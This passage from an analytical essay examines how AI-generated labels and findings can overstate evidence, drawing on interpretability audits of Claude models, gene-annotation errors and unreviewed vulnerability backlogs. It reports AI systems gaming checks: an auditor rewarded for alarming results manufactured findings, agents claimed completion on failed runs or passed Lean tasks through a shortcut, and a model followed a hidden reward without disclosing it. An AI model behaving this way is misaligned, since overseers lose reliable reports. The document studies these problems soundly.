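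The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. This is reasonable, but the attribution graph supports only the account of where the number came from. Reporting that an independent method had confirmed the NLA's findings would therefore overstate the support for the mention of deception.

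The researchers had no record against which to check descriptions suggesting that the model suspected a test, so they changed conditions that should make that suspicion more or less likely. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness changed the measured rate in the expected direction, and making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. The researchers concluded that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness, but warned that a measured rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

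### The objection that a description can identify without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, not that the description is right about what the activation does.

A description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the second could be missing or false without lowering the score. The second part raises the score only if it moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to the actual activation. The paper's deletion experiment is consistent with this, since false claims on the right subject helped the reconstruction more than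 unrelated ones.

Besides using the reconstruction score and the checks in the Opus 4.6 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions by editing them and using the results to steer the model. In the couplet about the carrot, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model ended the line with a rhyme that fit the edited description instead.

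In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Steering with the difference between the original description and a version that replaced "reward" with "penalty" made odd numbers much more common. But the setup was fragile, and the result did not seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

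The authors take this second experiment as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects which number the model chooses, but point out that it could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer. They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. A state that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass all three of the authors' tests, even if the model did not suspect it was being tested.

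This objection is valid for words like "belief" and "suspicion", which imply more than the experiments establish. It is weaker against using NLAs to generate hypotheses, as the paper recommends, because the faulty translations were real regardless of what the activation behind the descriptions represented.

Šekrst and Geld also argue that auditors lack independent checks where they need them most, because no one knows in advance whether a production model has hidden goals or engages in strategic deception. This seems somewhat too pessimistic. An auditor who suspects that a model exploits reward-model errors can predict other odd behaviours and look for them in conversation, without settling what the model believes. However, the auditor would have little to check if the model behaved well throughout the audit.

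A suggested test for such cases extends the paper's method. A researcher would edit only the part of a description that covers what a state does. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the score would not support that part. If it changed, the researcher could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changed as the description implied.

### False alarms on ordinary models

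The rates of 12–15% come from repeated investigations of one model with one hidden objective. An auditor that always reported reward-model bias would succeed in every one of these investigations but be useless on any other model. To measure false alarms, researchers would need to run the same auditor, with the same NLA, on models without a planted objective and count how often it reported one.

The closest NLA figures are for evaluation awareness. Anthropic found signs of it in less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations. In a smaller sample of internal coding sessions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found them in two of 50 (4%), but with so few sessions the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The verbalizer's output apparently reflected that topic, so a flag did not necessarily mean that the model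 thought it was being tested.

These rates also depend on how many descriptions the researchers read. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any one token mentioned an evaluation. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, this would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, assuming the errors were independent. Reading every token would produce more false alarms. It would also take far more compute, since the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

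Auditors that only converse with a model and see no labels or descriptions provide better data on targets without planted behaviours. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with hidden behaviours planted in their system prompts. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were and, separately, for correctly identifying planted behaviours. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

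Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included target models with nothing planted. These targets proved necessary to keep false positives low. In the best version, they made up half of each training batch, and the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false positives. It also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality, 72.7 to 68.0. An auditor can evidently learn not to flag models with nothing planted, but the score can't be assumed to hold for an auditor that reads NLA descriptions, which contain many more suspicious phrases it could mistake for evidence.

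### When an audit finds nothing

An NLA can miss something that is plain from the transcript. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it might be in an evaluation. The NLA measure detected evaluation awareness in fewer of these transcripts than simply reading the model's words did. This was partly because the remark usually fell outside the 50 sampled tokens, but even descriptions of tokens right next to it did not mention evaluation.

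Real targets may also be harder to audit than the model organism. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark on which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

Suppose an auditor investigates 1,000 models once each, and 100 of them have a hidden objective. If it detects 13% of those objectives, it correctly reports 13 models and misses 87. If it also raises a false alarm on 3% of the other 900 models, it makes 27 false reports, and about two-thirds of all its reports are wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it makes only about three false reports, and most of its reports are right. How seriously to take a report therefore depends on the false-alarm rate, which has not been measured. That rate makes almost no difference to the value of a clean result. In either case, about 9% of the models that pass have a hidden objective, compared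 with 10% before the audit.

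## How machine-made labels became accepted facts in gene databases

Automatic feature labels are only a few years old, so researchers have had little chance to watch a wrong one spread. Biologists, however, have been labelling genes with software since the 1990s. They have counted the errors, tracked them over time and followed individual mistakes from one database to the next.

### How a gene gets its label

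Most gene labels describe what a gene's protein does, such as which chemical reaction an enzyme speeds up. Finding this out in the laboratory is slow, so software instead compares the protein's sequence with those in a database and copies the label from the most similar labeled sequence. This often works because similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor and may have kept its function.

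Copying a label from one protein to a similar one fails when the two have evolved different functions. The enzymes in a superfamily, a large group with a common ancestor, share part of their chemistry but can carry out different reactions. Changing a few of a protein's amino acids may be enough to change what it does.

The newly labelled protein then joins the database, where it can be the best match for the next unlabelled protein. Suppose a label copied from a correct one is right 95% of the time, and copying never corrects an error. After five rounds of copying, 77% of the labels would be right, and after ten rounds, 60%. A user could not tell a tenth-round label from an original unless the database recorded where each label came from.

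People review very few of these labels. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) reported in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* that curators had reviewed only 0.3% of the nearly 185 million entries in UniProt, a major protein database.

### Error rates in four databases

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) checked 7,255 labelled sequences from 37 enzyme families whose functions were well established in the laboratory. To pass, a sequence had to match the known patterns of its superfamily and family, contain the amino acids needed for the reaction, and score high enough on a statistical model of the family.

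Three of the databases relied largely on automatic labels. Their average error rates varied widely between superfamilies:

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

In the worst superfamily, the average error rate was over 60%. In ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. Swiss-Prot, the human-curated part of UniProt, had an error rate at or near zero for four of the six superfamilies, although a few families had high error rates there too.

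The checks seem to have been accurate, since they agreed with new laboratory results for 26 of 27 sequences. But these superfamilies are probably harder to label than most proteins. Schnoes and colleagues also ignored qualifiers such as "predicted", so some of the errors they counted were labels marked as tentative. Swiss-Prot also has an advantage because it concentrates on proteins that scientists have already studied closely.

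About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. The error rates leave out a related problem that is close to claim creep. Pfam, a database of protein families, uses the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for protein regions that many different enzymes share. Other databases used the name for whole enzymes without mentioning Pfam. No enzyme in that superfamily carries out both reactions, but a reader would naturally assume that an enzyme with this name does.

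The error rate also rose over time. Almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Groups of similar sequences with the same wrong label often seemed to have started with one early mistake, though the records were too sparse to prove that copying caused the errors. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong labels, they found only three corrected. GenBank NR is partly an archive, and its labels belong to the scientists who submitted them, so its staff usually cannot change them.

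### How one wrong label became its own evidence

Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, followed a single error for 20 years. It concerns two enzymes that break down the same substance, ureidoglycolate. One releases urea and the other releases ammonia. Researchers had named the urea-releasing enzyme in yeast "ureidoglycolate hydrolase", but in 1992 the commission that classifies enzymes gave that name to the ammonia-releasing one. The confusion then spread:

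1. In October 1993, Swiss-Prot listed the yeast enzyme as releasing ammonia, which the paper it cited did not say.
2. Automatic copying spread the label to thousands of related genes.
3. Researchers studying the related gene in the bacterium *E. coli* confirmed that it was needed to break down ureidoglycolate. They measured a product that both reactions share, so they could not have noticed the mistake.
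4. Another group worked out the *E. coli* enzyme's three-dimensional structure and, in their paper, gave the reaction listed in the databases.
5. Databases then used that paper as evidence for the label.

A simple experiment shows that the label is wrong. Percudani and colleagues mixed the *E. coli* enzyme with ureidoglycolate and found that it did not release ammonia directly. Ammonia appeared only after they added urease, an enzyme that breaks down urea. Another laboratory had already shown that the *E. coli* enzyme releases urea, but most databases had kept the old label. Researchers studying a fungus that causes a dangerous lung disease had relied on that label to interpret their experiments.

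This error began in a curated database. Curation reduces the number of errors, but the remaining ones may do more damage because people who maintain other databases trust the source and copy from it.

### Newer measurements

Rembeza and Engqvist ran laboratory tests of the labels on one class of enzymes in BRENDA, a large enzyme database. They chose 122 proteins to represent the class and managed to produce 65 in a testable form. Of the 24 that contained the structural unit typical of this class, 14 worked as labelled. The other 41 lacked that unit, and the tests suggested that these proteins had other functions.

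Rembeza and Engqvist estimated that at least 78% of the class's labels were wrong, because 78% of its proteins lacked the typical unit. They extrapolated this from a fairly small number of tests. Two and a half years later, the class had grown from 601 sequences to 1,659, but the number with the unit had fallen by 11. By the same reasoning, 87% of the labels were now wrong. Across BRENDA, about 18% of sequences were too unlike any tested enzyme in their class to justify their labels.

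The newest figures come from curators who revised the entries for ten bacterial genomes. In *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026) estimate that the curators changed the functional description of 13% of the proteins in an average genome (range 5% to 23%). The share of wrong labels may differ from this, because some changes only gave a first label to a "hypothetical protein" or made a vague label more precise. The curators also relied mainly on published experiments, so they could easily have missed errors in proteins that nobody had studied.

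Machine learning has not solved the problem. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 453 labels that a neural network had given to poorly understood *E. coli* proteins. Existing evidence contradicted 245 of them (54%). Another 166 were correct, but all but three of those repeated what UniProt already contained or were less precise than it. The network labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme, although none resembled one.

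These studies measured different things in different proteins, so their results cannot be combined into an overall error rate. As with feature labels, the error rate in one collection is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Evidence codes and whether users heed them

The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, has a partial remedy. Each of its labels comes with a reference and an evidence code that records what kind of evidence supports it. *A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology* (2020) lists 21 codes, including these:

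| Code | Basis for the label |
|---|---|
| IDA | A direct laboratory test |
| IMP | The effect of a mutation in the gene |
| ISS | Similarity to another sequence or structure, with a curator's review |
| TAS | An author's statement with a traceable source |
| IEA | An automatic method, with no curator's review of the individual label |

IEA is by far the most common code, accounting for more than 98% of all labels according to *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012). The share is lower for well-studied species. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (2018) puts it at 57% for human genes in January 2015. The Gene Ontology also had more than 1.1 million labels based on experiments by July 2025, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues,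 2025). Its curators have so far left out labels predicted by the newest AI methods because the predictions are not precise enough.

Nobody seems to have counted how many users pay attention to the codes, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Škunca and colleagues say that many users give IEA labels less weight or leave them out. *ScGOclust* (2025), a tool for comparing cell types across species, excludes them in its recommended settings. But Lee and Park (2026), in *How far can you borrow?*, say that researchers studying a species with few labels usually borrow every label from a better-known relative, whatever the code.

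These researchers may have little choice. Lee and Park tried borrowing only labels based on experiments, but just 30 of 111 species had enough of them. Even with those 30, the results matched the correct ones less well than when they borrowed all labels (0.42 compared with 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match).

It is also unclear that users should always avoid IEA labels. Škunca and colleagues took the labels in a January 2008 database and checked what had happened to them by January 2011. They defined reliability as

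reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + contradicted + removed)

where new experiments had confirmed or contradicted a label, or the database had removed it. IEA labels averaged 0.52. Labels that curators had assigned without direct experimental evidence averaged only 0.33, or 0.58 after the researchers excluded one troublesome code. The measure is imperfect, since a database can remove a label that is correct and scientists seldom record what a gene does not do. Still, it suggests that human review without an experiment may add little.

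An evidence code records how a label arose but doesn't measure how likely it is to be right. Even a code for experimental evidence would not have exposed the ureidoglycolate error if it had pointed to the structure paper, because that paper reported a real experiment that did not test the reaction.

### How citation alone made a hypothesis look like a fact

Scientists can produce the same effect without software by citing one another. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg studied the belief that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres.

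Ten papers contained original data on the question. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, researchers examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands. Yet 94% of the citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones.

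Much of the belief's apparent support came from reviews. Greenberg counted about 220,000 supportive citation paths, or chains of papers in which each cites the next for the claim. About 95% of these paths passed through four review articles by one research group, which added no data.

Some papers also made the claim sound more certain. An earlier paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it, without any new experiment, as showing that the deposits appear before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations given for statements about this timing were to papers that did not discuss it.

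Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found biased citation or invented facts in eight. Some applicants used an unproven claim to justify their proposed research.

Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true, and one disputed belief cannot show how common this is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014) describes a similar pattern in the literature supporting a cancer operation, where a paper questioning the operation's effectiveness received only two citations.

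### How far the comparison with feature labels goes

Gene labels and feature labels both take much less work to produce than to check, and information about where they came from tends to get lost. Calling a feature "the deception feature" when it was tested only on text about deception is much like giving a whole enzyme the Pfam name of one of its domains.

Copying has so far mattered less for feature labels than for gene labels. The labelling model usually works from each feature's own passages, so a mistake about one feature does not automatically spread to others. That could change if more researchers train labelling models on existing labels, as Meng and colleagues did with Neuronpedia's. Wrong labels may also have less time to spread because developers replace their models every few months, although a claim in a system card can outlast the model.

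The most important difference is that biologists can often determine whether a gene's label is right. Schnoes and colleagues chose enzymes because their functions are precisely defined, and Percudani and colleagues could test for ammonia. For a feature labelled "deception", researchers would first have to agree whether the label means the feature responds to text about deception, is active when the model deceives, or makes the model deceive. Swiss-Prot's success may be hard to repeat for features because its curators can consult experiments. The experts who labelled features by hand scored worse than the software, and there was no independent way to check which labels were right.

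Laboratory tests do not always show that a label is correct, either. The neural network's developers tested one of its predictions, for a protein called YciO, and found the expected reaction in a test tube. But de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues point out that YciO was more than 10,000 times slower than the enzyme known to perform this function, and that it does not perform it in living cells. Steering experiments on features have the same limitation, because they can show that a feature is able to produce an effect without showing that it does so when the model runs normally.

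Many gene products also have several functions. The Gene Ontology gives each function its own label and evidence, and researchers could similarly label what activates a feature separately from what the feature does. But this works only if the feature is a meaningful unit. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* (2025) describes a fruit-fly "gene" that was probably seven separate genes merged by mistake, so no single label could have described it properly. Biologists can look for the real boundaries by comparing the merged gene with well-studied genes in related species. Meng and colleagues, who found no coherent pattern in most of the features they checked, had no comparable way to find the right units.

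## When AI agents produce findings faster than people can check them

The backlog of unreviewed gene labels took decades to build up, but AI agents can now create a backlog of unchecked findings in weeks. Agents have begun to investigate features and describe what they find, so people who study a model's internals can expect more findings than they have time to check. They must set the rest aside or rely on them unchecked. The most informative figures on such backlogs come from theoretical research and software security, where people have counted the findings they received and the ones they checked.

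### Seven months of review from a few weeks of output

In an experiment at Purdue University, Gusev and Bernal Neira (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026) gave ordinary coding agents a research area, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making correct, useful progress. They supplied no scientific ideas. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, through subscriptions costing $800 a month in total.

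Within a few weeks, the agents produced 1,699 pages of drafts and many more notes. The researchers grouped these into 45 potential papers, mostly in optimization theory, and eight proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. If each of the 53 items took three working days to check, one person would need more than seven months to check them all. In one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the researchers could read in a week.

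The 160 days are an estimate of the remaining work, and the researchers think three days per item is probably too low. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but that part was too small to show how much of the rest is sound.

They also cite two mathematics projects in which people had to sort through AI output. In one, automated grading selected 77 results, and experts reviewed only 15 of them. In the other, an AI system worked through 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders found 63 of 200 to be correct and 13 to be meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries.

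Checking a finding can take much longer than producing it, as a case in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* shows. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, an AI agent proposed five explanations within two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Penadés could recognize it immediately because the team had already done the experiments. Another laboratory would have needed years of testing to find out which explanation was right.

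### Time spent checking, and whether AI helps with it

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Many of them presumably still save time overall. The figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught, so it can't show whether the checking was adequate.

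In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report a randomized experiment on checking published research. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a social-science study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce certain results, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

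Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also found fewer errors of every kind and took longer. The difference between 94% and 91% is too small to mean much, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams.

These events took place between February and November 2024, so the 37% is a poor guide to current agents. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound on what AI can do. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the top score on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations, was 21% in 2024, and that a late-2025 model reached 78%.

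The result for major errors also needs repeating with newer models, but the underlying problem could persist as models improve. Rerunning code to get the published number is easier to automate than noticing that the code computes the wrong thing. An agent can easily recalculate a feature label's detection score, but a reviewer also has to notice if the test passages have little to do with the claim.

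### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic uses Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Much of this work belongs to Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Outside security firms try to reproduce the findings, and confirmed ones go to the software's maintainers, the people who look after it. On the public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks this work, the counts for 2 November were:

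| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the independent check | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates, leaving 31,590 unreviewed. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had reported over 29,000 candidates on 8 October, about 6,000 of them reviewed. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Over the next 25 days, the number of candidates seems to have grown by almost 9,000 and the number reviewed by a few hundred. The October figures are rounded and may already have been slightly old, but the backlog was clearly growing.

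VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, harshly criticized Anthropic's Glasswing project in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

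The German news site KIberblick compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard. *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the dashboard's higher figure of 629 includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. Neither figure measures how many findings were correct, because maintainers have backlogs and can take a long time to patch a flaw.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have published more direct evidence about the quality of AI findings. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by the project's founder, describes how the security team spent hours on five issues reported by Claude Mythos Preview. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, also by Stenberg, describes a later batch of 45 reports. Five identified vulnerabilities, 36 identified ordinary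 bugs and three described things that were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

These results are compatible with the outside firms' 94% confirmation rate because Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code attackers can't normally reach. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) described real bugs, but only five (11%) described vulnerabilities.

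Both percentages are fair summaries of the same batch, but they measure different things. The same confusion can arise when a reviewer confirms a feature label without saying which claim about the feature they checked.

### A worked example of triage

Suppose AI agents study a chat model's features and report 1,000 findings a week, such as "feature 4417 is active when the model misleads a user". Only 50 of them are real. An automated screen catches 80% of the real findings and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

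| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| False | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the flagged findings are real, close to the 63 out of 200 in the Erdős project. Most of the flags are false alarms, as they are when a single feature is used to detect a rare behaviour.

If people can check 40 of the 135 findings each week and choose them at random, they will find about 12 of the real ones. About 28 of the 95 left unchecked will also be real. Accepting all 95 would admit about 67 false findings a week, while discarding them would lose the 28 real ones. If they are kept for later, the backlog will reach 4,940 findings after a year, and reviewers would need more than two years to clear it even if the agents stopped.

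Doubling the number of reviewers would still leave 55 findings unchecked each week. Cutting the screen's false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would help much more. The screen would then flag about 50 findings a week, 81% of them real, and the backlog would grow by fewer than ten a week. But if the agents became twice as productive and nothing else changed, the backlog's weekly growth would rise from 95 to 230.

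The example assumes that checkers never make mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. If reviewers here caught a third of the false findings they checked, about 19 false findings a week would still pass, alongside 12 real ones. A single finding may be easier to check than a manuscript, so this estimate could be too pessimistic.

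*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) estimates by simple extrapolation that the gap between agents' work and human checking will grow by a factor of about 250 to 30,000 within five years. The estimate uses the length of tasks agents can complete as a measure of how much needs checking. But a longer task may still produce only one finding, so the range is not a useful forecast of backlogs.

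A growing pile is not claim creep in itself, but it can lead to claim creep in at least three ways.

### Alarming labels go to the front of the queue

Reviewers who can check only 40 of 135 findings have to choose, and a label is much quicker to read than the evidence behind it. They will open a finding labeled "sabotage" before one labeled "switching languages". This is sensible if alarming labels tend to indicate serious problems, but a label score doesn't measure how well a label predicts severity.

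Severity ratings for software flaws suggest how badly this can work. KIberblick relays an analysis cited by VulnCheck in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The figures are second-hand and may not cover the same findings. But if about nine in ten findings are rated critical or high, the rating does little to help people decide which to check first.

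Dull labels can also help reveal real problems. Descriptions that mentioned Russian helped uncover the faulty translations in Claude Opus 4.6's training data, but they would probably have waited a long time in a queue sorted by how alarming each label sounded.

Selective checking also makes it hard to draw conclusions about the unchecked findings. The 94% confirmation rate for software flaws covers only the 6,376 findings that the outside firms reviewed. The other 31,590 may well be different, because Anthropic gives priority to reporting findings that seem serious. Applying the 94% rate to them would imply almost 30,000 further vulnerabilities, but that estimate could be wrong. A team that checked its most striking deception findings and confirmed most of them could make the same mistake by assuming that most of its unchecked findings are also correct.

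The order of the queue could eventually influence the agents too. When Rosu and Wang rewarded their auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. A team that trained its agents to produce the kind of finding reviewers choose to open would be rewarding them in a similar way.

### "Flagged by the system" starts to sound like "found"

In the worked example, someone could write that the system flagged 95 further cases of deception this week. That would be true, but many readers would think there were about 95 real cases, when the expected number is 28. The next person to summarize it might write "identified" instead of "flagged". After a year, the total of 4,940 flags would sound like overwhelming evidence, although about 70% of them would be false.

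The coverage of Anthropic's ledger contains a real example. Poireault writes that 5,276 of the findings in it "have been validated as real unique vulnerabilities", but these were the entries that nobody had marked as duplicates or withdrawn. Anthropic states on its dashboard that it sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers and that these reports may contain false positives, so many of the 5,276 had not been through the independent check. Poireault's article is mostly critical of the project, so this was probably a slip.

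General statements about checking can also become outdated as a backlog grows. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, describes the company's reports as generally reflecting findings that a human security researcher has confirmed. By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports without the independent check, some because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic discloses this on the dashboard, but a maintainer who has read only the policy might trust a report too much.

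Ten of the 865 findings that the screen did not flag are real, yet a summary could easily describe all 865 as cleared. To judge claims about flagged or unflagged findings, a reader needs to know how many items a system examined, flagged and discarded. Anthropic did not report how many items its monitor flagged, or how many it discarded, during the training of Mythos Preview.

### A second AI's approval passes for verification

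A team with 95 unchecked findings might reasonably ask another model to review them. But if the team records the approved ones as "verified", later readers will probably assume that a person checked them or that someone ran a new experiment.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains why agreement between AI systems can mean very little. If two systems misread a claim in the same way, they will agree, so their agreement doesn't show that they tested what the author meant. Suppose one model reads forty passages about fraud, spies and phishing and labels feature 4417 "deception". A second model that reads the same passages will probably approve the label. If the claim under review is that the feature is active when the model being studied deceives its users, neither reviewing model has looked at an example of that.

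Gusev and Bernal Neira cite results that give further reason for caution, although all of them come from models older than the best current ones. On a benchmark of 97 scientific workflows, three-quarters of the failed runs examined from one agent program still ended with a message that the work was complete. In another study, human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed automated review.

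Outsiders often can't repeat the check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Mo describes an evaluation of two "AI scientist" systems in which problems such as favourable choices of dataset were easy to miss in the finished paper. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them.

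The Gene Ontology avoids part of this problem by giving automatic labels their own evidence code. If the invented team recorded "approved by a second model" instead of "verified", readers would at least know what kind of check the team had used.

### How much AI checkers can relieve the backlog

AI checking can still be very useful. In the worked example, suppose that a second AI screen reviews the 135 flagged findings. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

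| Second screen | Real findings passed | False findings passed | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of real findings and makes independent errors | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Catches 80% of real findings but repeats half the first screen's false alarms | 32 | 47.5 | 40% |
| Is a copy of the first screen | 40 | 95 | 30% |

If the second screen's errors were independent of the first's, people would have about 42 findings to check each week and could almost keep up, but eight more real findings would be lost. If the second screen were a copy of the first, the backlog would stay the same, and every finding in it would have two approvals.

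Current models seem to be well short of independence. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges agreed so often in their errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two votes if r is about 0.44. Even an unlimited number of such judges would then be worth less than 2.3 votes. Adding a different kind of check, such as a model from another developer or a rerun of the experiment, should therefore help more than adding similar judges.

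Gusev and Bernal Neira rightly argue that the fair comparison is with ordinary human review, which also misses a lot. In their experiment, agents found and corrected every known error before a person looked at the work. For example, the agents built software to certify lower bounds for a set of 289 optimization problems and at first reported 269 successes. A later audit by agents found that the software was accepting steps it should have rejected. After repairing it, the agents certified 203, though none of the original bounds turned out to be false.

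Agents can also do checks that people seldom have time for. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers. In another study, automated verifiers with access to execution logs caught nearly all the failures researchers had planted, though they were worse at noticing when a paper didn't match its code.

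A checker may become less accurate once the systems it judges can adapt to it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scientific publishing and concludes that fixed tests can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can query them and adjust their papers. The agent that reworded a label 45 times to raise its score by 2% was adapting to its checker in the same way, on a small scale. Teams will therefore need to keep measuring how often their AI checkers are wrong, for instance by having people recheck a sample.

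### Why a machine can check a proof but not a feature label

Mathematicians have a stronger remedy for backlogs because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once, far more than referees could read in a reasonable time. According to Eigner and colleagues, about 42% of the main results had formal versions in Lean.

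A formal proof can be checked without judging what the theorem means, because each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, we can write the number as 2k. Its square is 4k², which equals 2 × 2k², so the square is even. These few lines cover infinitely many numbers, and the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the previous ones and the definition of "even".

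Some human judgement is still necessary, because Lean checks the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the one the author meant. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a formal statement that has "prime" where the text has "odd" and still passes. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a group of research agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original claim. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is shorter.

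Most of the effort in checking a feature label goes into comparing the test with the claim. A program can calculate exactly how active feature 4417 is on a given passage, but it can't determine whether the passage is deceptive, because no agreed definition of deception is precise enough for it to apply. People could reasonably disagree about whether a poker bluff, a surprise party or an actor reading a liar's lines counts. A language model can sort such passages, but someone would have to check its judgements. Even then, the test covers only the passages it includes, unlike the proof about even numbers, which covers every case.

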